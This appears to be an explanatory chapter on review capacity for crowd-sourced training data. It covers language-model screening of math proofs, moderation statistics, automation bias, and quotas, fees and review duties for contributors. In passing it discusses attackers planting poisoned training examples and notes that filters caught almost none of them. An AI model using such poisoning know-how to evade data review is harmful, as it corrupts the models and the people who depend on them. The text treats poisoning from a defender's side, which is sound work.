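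A neglected queue also prevents the program from learning. Lykouris and Weng simulated a program that had no human decisions about videos to learn from and kept videos online by default. Reviewers worked from the longer queue, which always held texts, so they never reached a video. Roughly 38,000 videos stayed up, although 95% of them were harmful. The program couldn't correct its mistake because only human review could have revealed it.

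Lykouris and Weng solved this by letting the program move an item to the front of the queue when the classification for that type of item was uncertain. The program could move only one item at a time, so this used little of the review capacity, and it soon learned that most videos were harmful. A project that never reads established contributors' work has the same problem, because its estimate that only 0.1% of their items are bad could be years out of date.

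## Can automatic screening or limits on submission relieve reviewers?

When contributions far exceed review capacity, most items stay unread however well a project divides its reviewers' time. The project can then let a program make some of the decisions or take in fewer contributions.

### What a screening threshold saves

A screening program typically scores each item, and the project chooses the threshold for rejection. A stricter threshold rejects more bad items but also more good ones. If good items are rare and valuable, the project can decide what share of them it is willing to lose, then choose the strictest threshold that stays within that limit.

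Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested automatic screening on solutions to mathematical problems. A language model first reads the whole solution, then its halves and quarters, and lists possible errors. A second model judges each proposed error 16 times as substantial, minor or not an error. The solution's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes that any one proposed error receives, since a single mistake can invalidate a proof.

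The researchers used fairly weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the screener to solve. The table shows the results after they trained the second model, with the rejection rate for valid solutions held at 5%. The last two columns are for a hypothetical 10,000 solutions, of which 100 are valid. Without screening, an expert would have to read 100 solutions for each valid one.

| Test set | Invalid solutions screened out | Invalid solutions that still pass | Solutions read per valid one found |
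|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (undergraduate competition) | 89.6% | 1,030 | 12 |
| Hard2Verify (competition level) | 83.2% | 1,663 | 19 |
| FirstProof-Eval (research level) | 62.3% | 3,732 | 40 |

The last column comes from the formula

$$\text{solutions read per valid one} = 1 + \frac{(1-v)(1-r)}{v(1-f)}$$

where $v$ is the share of solutions that are valid, $r$ is the share of invalid ones screened out and $f$ is the share of valid ones wrongly rejected. At two hours per solution, finding one valid solution would take an expert between 24 and 81 hours instead of 200. The saving is smallest on research problems, where expert time is probably scarcest, and five of the 100 valid solutions are lost.

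These figures are uncertain because the three sets contain only 50, 37 and 35 valid solutions. A limit of 5% allows two wrong rejections in the first set and one in each of the others, but the true rate of wrong rejections could be about 14%. Nie and colleagues also chose each threshold on the same solutions they used to measure the result. In a fairer check, they set the threshold for the untrained version on 100 other competition solutions. That version then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones, so the threshold carried over well to similar problems.

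Allowing more wrong rejections doesn't always screen out many more invalid solutions. On the research problems, raising the limit on wrong rejections from 5% to 10% increased the share of invalid solutions screened out only from 62.3% to 62.7%. The program can reject a solution only for an error that its first stage flags, so no threshold will catch an error that stage misses.

The experts who read the remaining solutions make mistakes too. Specialists with doctoral-level training marked 42 solutions in Hard2Verify as valid, but a recheck found that five were not.

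A project also has to decide which errors justify rejection. With stronger models, the system found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main results still held after correction. A screen that rejected every paper with a nontrivial mistake would have excluded all 11.

### Which pile should people read?

Most contributions to training data are good, so a project may want people to read the ones a screening program flags rather than the ones it passes. Suppose a program with the error rates from Hard2Verify screens a million contributions, of which 1 in 1,000 is bad. It flags 832 of the 1,000 bad items and about 50,000 good ones. If the project discards the flagged items and has people read the rest, they still have to read about 949,000. If it accepts the rest unread and has people check the flagged items, they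 read about 51,000, which is 95% fewer.

But automatic screening misses 168 of the 1,000 bad items, and these get in however carefully people read. If reviewers recognise 80% of the flagged bad items, the whole process catches 666. The result could be far worse for deliberately planted examples, since several of the filters that researchers have tried on them caught almost nothing.

Large platforms already leave most removals to automated systems. In the second half of 2025, TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU. According to TikTok's figures, quoted in Social Media Today (2026), automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and 97.6% of their decisions proved correct. If both percentages apply to all removals, automated systems removed about 105 million items, about 2.5 million of them wrongly, and people were involved in about 7 million removals.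 Shopifreaks gives an automated share of 94.1% for the first half of 2026.

Neither percentage shows how much the programs left up, and TikTok's worldwide figures are a reason for some caution even about the 97.6%. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is twice the 2.4% error rate for automated decisions in the EU. The two rates don't contradict each other, because the worldwide figure includes removals by people and covers other countries. But the 4.8% leaves out any wrong removals that nobody re-examined.

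### How a filter changes the reviewer's work

When a program decides the cases it is sure about, people get the harder ones, and the mix of cases they see changes. Pesenti and colleagues tested three methods for passing a program's uncertain cases to a person. In one set of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the programs passed on a tenth of all images, that tenth included 38–48% of the images with the condition. If the condition was as common in the test images as in the training images, it made up 12–15% of what a doctor would see.

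The researchers also made one class rare in training by removing many of its examples from a set of tweets that people had labelled for hate speech and offensive language. That class then grew from about half of the tweets passed on to around 90%, because the programs were least sure about the kind of item they had seldom seen.

A higher share of bad items should make reviewers less likely to miss them, but people in the galaxy experiment did worse on the common type when the mix was uneven. A further analysis found that the longer participants in the uneven groups had given the same answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched, which may explain the result. Pesenti and colleagues propose telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven, though they didn't test whether this helps.

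Reviewers see a smaller share of bad items if they read only what the program has passed. Suppose 10% of contributions are bad, and the program again catches 83.2% of them and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. Only 1.9% of the remaining items are then bad. In the earlier model of a reviewer who sets the threshold to make the fewest mistakes, this raises the share of bad items the reviewer misses from 54% to 83% of those they read. Of every 1,000 bad items submitted, the program would catch 832 and the reviewer only 28 more, after reading 87% of all contributions. The real gain could be even smaller, because the bad items the program missed may also be harder for a person to recognise.

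### Following the machine's advice

Reviewers often see the program's verdict before reaching their own, and may follow it when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

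That gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. Comparing people who received bad advice with people who received none isolates the harm better. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled such studies of medical decision software and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Neither result comes from a study of training data review, where people have less time to think but may also give less weight to the program's advice.

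Even a modest tendency for reviewers to agree with a screening program matters if a project counts on two independent checks. Suppose the program misses 168 of 1,000 bad items, and a person who reads all of them recognises 80%. If their errors are independent, 34 bad items get past both. If the person accepts whatever the program accepted, all 168 get past, as many as with no human review.

More accurate screening programs may make it harder to stop reviewers from copying the program's verdict. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a theoretical result by Bastani and Cachon that employers must pay supervisors more to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. A cheaper precaution is to show reviewers the verdict only after they have made a first judgement. Gold items that the program is known to get wrong would reveal which reviewers are copying it.

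Advice is also probably more useful when it identifies a specific error. A reader can check "step four divides by a number that could be zero" in a minute, but can do little with "this proof is 70% likely to be wrong". In Nie and colleagues' experiments, language models were much better at judging a specific proposed error than at judging a whole solution. Whether this is also true of hurried human reviewers has yet to be tested.

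### When volume stays above capacity

Screening reduces the amount people must read at a given moment, but submissions may keep growing. *Flow-by-Flow* makes this the basis of an argument for limits. Review at the required depth is possible only if

$$V \times L \leq C$$

where $V$ is the number of submissions in a period, $L$ is the time each one needs and $C$ is the reviewer time available. If the left side stays above the right, reviewers must skip some submissions or read them all less thoroughly. The institution still approves and rejects things, but its approval no longer means that anyone has checked them properly.

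If the required reading time grows by a fraction $g$ each year while capacity stays the same, overload begins after

$$\frac{\ln(\text{capacity} / \text{current load})}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. With reviewers busy half the time and 30% annual growth, that is 2.6 years. Doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by another 2.6 years. A screen that permanently removed 95% of the reading, like the one in the million-item example, would postpone it by 11.4 years, or by 4.3 years if submissions doubled annually. Stopping growth would prevent overload altogether.

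The argument depends on submissions growing steadily and reviewing capacity growing much more slowly. A screening program that improves every year could slow the growth in what people must read, rather than reducing the amount only once. *Flow-by-Flow* replies that someone must check the program if a person is accountable for the result. That reply is persuasive for a court or a patent office, but weaker for a developer, who usually has no duty to have a person approve each training example and can discard whatever the program flags. A developer who commissions ratings also decides how many to order, so overload there results from poor planning. The argument fits volunteer projects best, because they can't control how much strangers send.

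*Flow-by-Flow* proposes to control the load without judging anyone's work, because judging it would use up reviewers' time or rely on a program that can err. A computer would count features such as pages, references and patent claims, divide each count by the usual figure for the field, and multiply the results, counting any result below 1 as 1. A paper with twice the usual length and twice the usual references would score 4. Ordinary submissions would go straight into the queue. For a very demanding submission, or one above a contributor's allowance, the submitter would first have to spend some time, for example by waiting several hours at an office that checks identity documents. The paper offers this odd requirement only to prove that such a system is possible, in the hope that someone will find a less burdensome one.

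Reviewers would also work a fixed number of hours, so a surge in submissions could lengthen the queue but not make them hurry. The institution would then have to admit fewer submissions or let people wait longer. In simulations, overload came in year 8 with the full scheme in the median case, compared with year 5 when relying on extra reviewers and better tools. The ranges for growth and effectiveness were assumed rather than measured. If submitters learned to get around the score within about six years, the advantage disappeared in most runs. Limits on the number of submissions stayed effective longer, although they achieved little where volume was already stable.

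### Who pays for a limit

A quota doesn't affect most contributors, but it restricts those with many good submissions. It may also do little to reduce reviewers' work. Xing and Brian found that only 101 of 64,648 authors in ICLR's previous round exceeded the new limit of 20 papers, although one had submitted 54. Together, the 101 exceeded the limit by 721 authorships, so enforcing it would have removed at most 721 of 19,814 papers, or 3.6%. A tighter quota, like arXiv's two papers a month, affects more people and gives them more reason to evade it. They can open extra accounts, let co-authors submit, or combine several pieces of work into one long submission, which lowers the number of submissions but may not reduce the amount of reading.

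Requiring proof of identity makes extra accounts harder to open. Contributors have to hand over personal data, which the project has to check and protect. People without suitable documents can't take part, and people who write under a pseudonym for their own safety may not want to. An identity check at sign-up also can't stop someone from lending or selling a verified account, as the trade in annotation accounts shows.

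A fee can slow honest contributors more than attackers. At $1 per item, someone who wanted to donate 1,000 translations would pay $1,000. An attacker who had to submit 2,500 planted examples to get 250 through would pay $2,500, which anyone with a serious reason could afford. Fees also change what people submit. *Flow-by-Flow* reports that after the European Patent Office introduced charges for additional claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

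A refundable deposit distinguishes better between good and bad contributors. If reviewers reject 5% of an honest person's items and 90% of a spammer's, a $10 deposit on each item costs the honest person an average of 50 cents per item and the spammer $9. But someone still has to judge each item before returning the money, and an honest contributor loses $10 whenever a reviewer wrongly rejects an item. People who can't spare the deposit while they wait are shut out, even if they would get all of it back.

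Reputation systems put the burden on newcomers instead, because they have to earn trust before reviewers take them seriously. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors made up 49% of all contributors but supplied only 1.7% of the changes. A project that turned them away would lose few changes but about half of its contributors, including some who might have become regulars. Attackers can also get past a reputation check by buying a reputation or, as Jia Tan did, patiently earning one.

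Reviewers can assess contributions without relying on reputation. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people with experience of code review about pull requests that AI had largely written. Respondents were generally open to these, but they wanted a limited change, an explanation that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. They judged newcomers more by visible participation in the current review than by their profiles. These requirements move work from reviewers back to contributors, and a beginner can meet them on the first day. However, the survey recorded only what people said they would do, and a contributor could also have a chatbot answer the reviewer's questions.

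### Making contributors review

A duty to review requires contributors to replace the reviewing time they use. Its fairness depends on the details, as ICLR's rules for 2027 show. Xing and Brian estimated how much reviewing each person causes by dividing each paper's reviews equally among its authors. By that estimate, someone who must register as the reviewer for a single paper owes 4.45 times as much reviewing as they cause, while someone with 20 papers owes 0.45 times as much.

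The shortage of reviews comes from people who owe no reviews, who far outnumber prolific authors. Authors with three or more papers are not to blame, since together they would supply about 24,000 more reviews than their papers need.

The higher limit for teams with a published author is easier to exploit. Suppose an unpublished researcher has 20 papers ready but could submit only one alone. The researcher gains by sharing credit with a published colleague as long as they keep more than 5% of the credit for each paper, since 5% of the credit for 20 papers equals full credit for one. The colleague may contribute little beyond a name and the promised reviews.

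If that colleague then fails to deliver the reviews, the newcomer's paper may be rejected, because the conference can reject every paper by an author with three or more submissions who neglects this duty. In the earlier round, 899 papers had only one qualified author, who also had at least three submissions. Co-authors could lose those papers if that person did not review.

Xing and Brian suggest making reviewing duty proportional to the number of papers submitted, with each qualified author owing about 0.87 reviews per paper. Teams without a published author would face the same limit as everyone else, so they would have no reason to add one. Unfinished reviews would count against the author's allowance for the next conference instead of leading to immediate rejections. Applied to the same papers, this would cover all the required reviews while exempting 35% of authors.

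No such formula can make people review well. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 in full, and requiring authors to review more gives them another reason to have AI write their reviews. In an annotation project, contributors who must check each other's work could also approve their accomplices' items. Random assignment and audit samples would limit both problems but would take up some of the reviewer time that the duty was meant to save.

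### The case for staying open

A limit immediately harms the people it shuts out, while its benefit to everyone else is harder to establish. *Flow-by-Flow* concedes that its scheme would burden people with disabilities and people in poor or remote places, in exchange for perhaps only a few more years of proper review. For training data, narrowing the group of contributors may also narrow what a model learns. A project for a rare language might lose its few knowledgeable speakers to a fee or an identity check that a large English project could impose without much loss.

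The reply is that letting everyone submit doesn't guarantee a fair reading. When there is too much to read, good contributions wait for months, or reviewers judge them by signs such as whether the contributor comes from a famous university. *Flow-by-Flow* therefore distinguishes the right to submit from a right to immediate review. Hospitals accept all patients but treat the most urgent first, and a project could likewise let everyone submit while limiting how many items from each person enter the queue in a week.

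A per-person limit on submissions seems the best starting point for an overloaded volunteer project, because it doesn't affect a newcomer with one item and only delays a prolific contributor. If the queue still grows, the project could choose among the waiting items by lottery, which favours neither wealth nor reputation as long as people can't enter under several names. Stricter conditions for newcomers are harder to justify unless an audit sample has shown that their items are worse. When submissions fall, the project can lift the limit.
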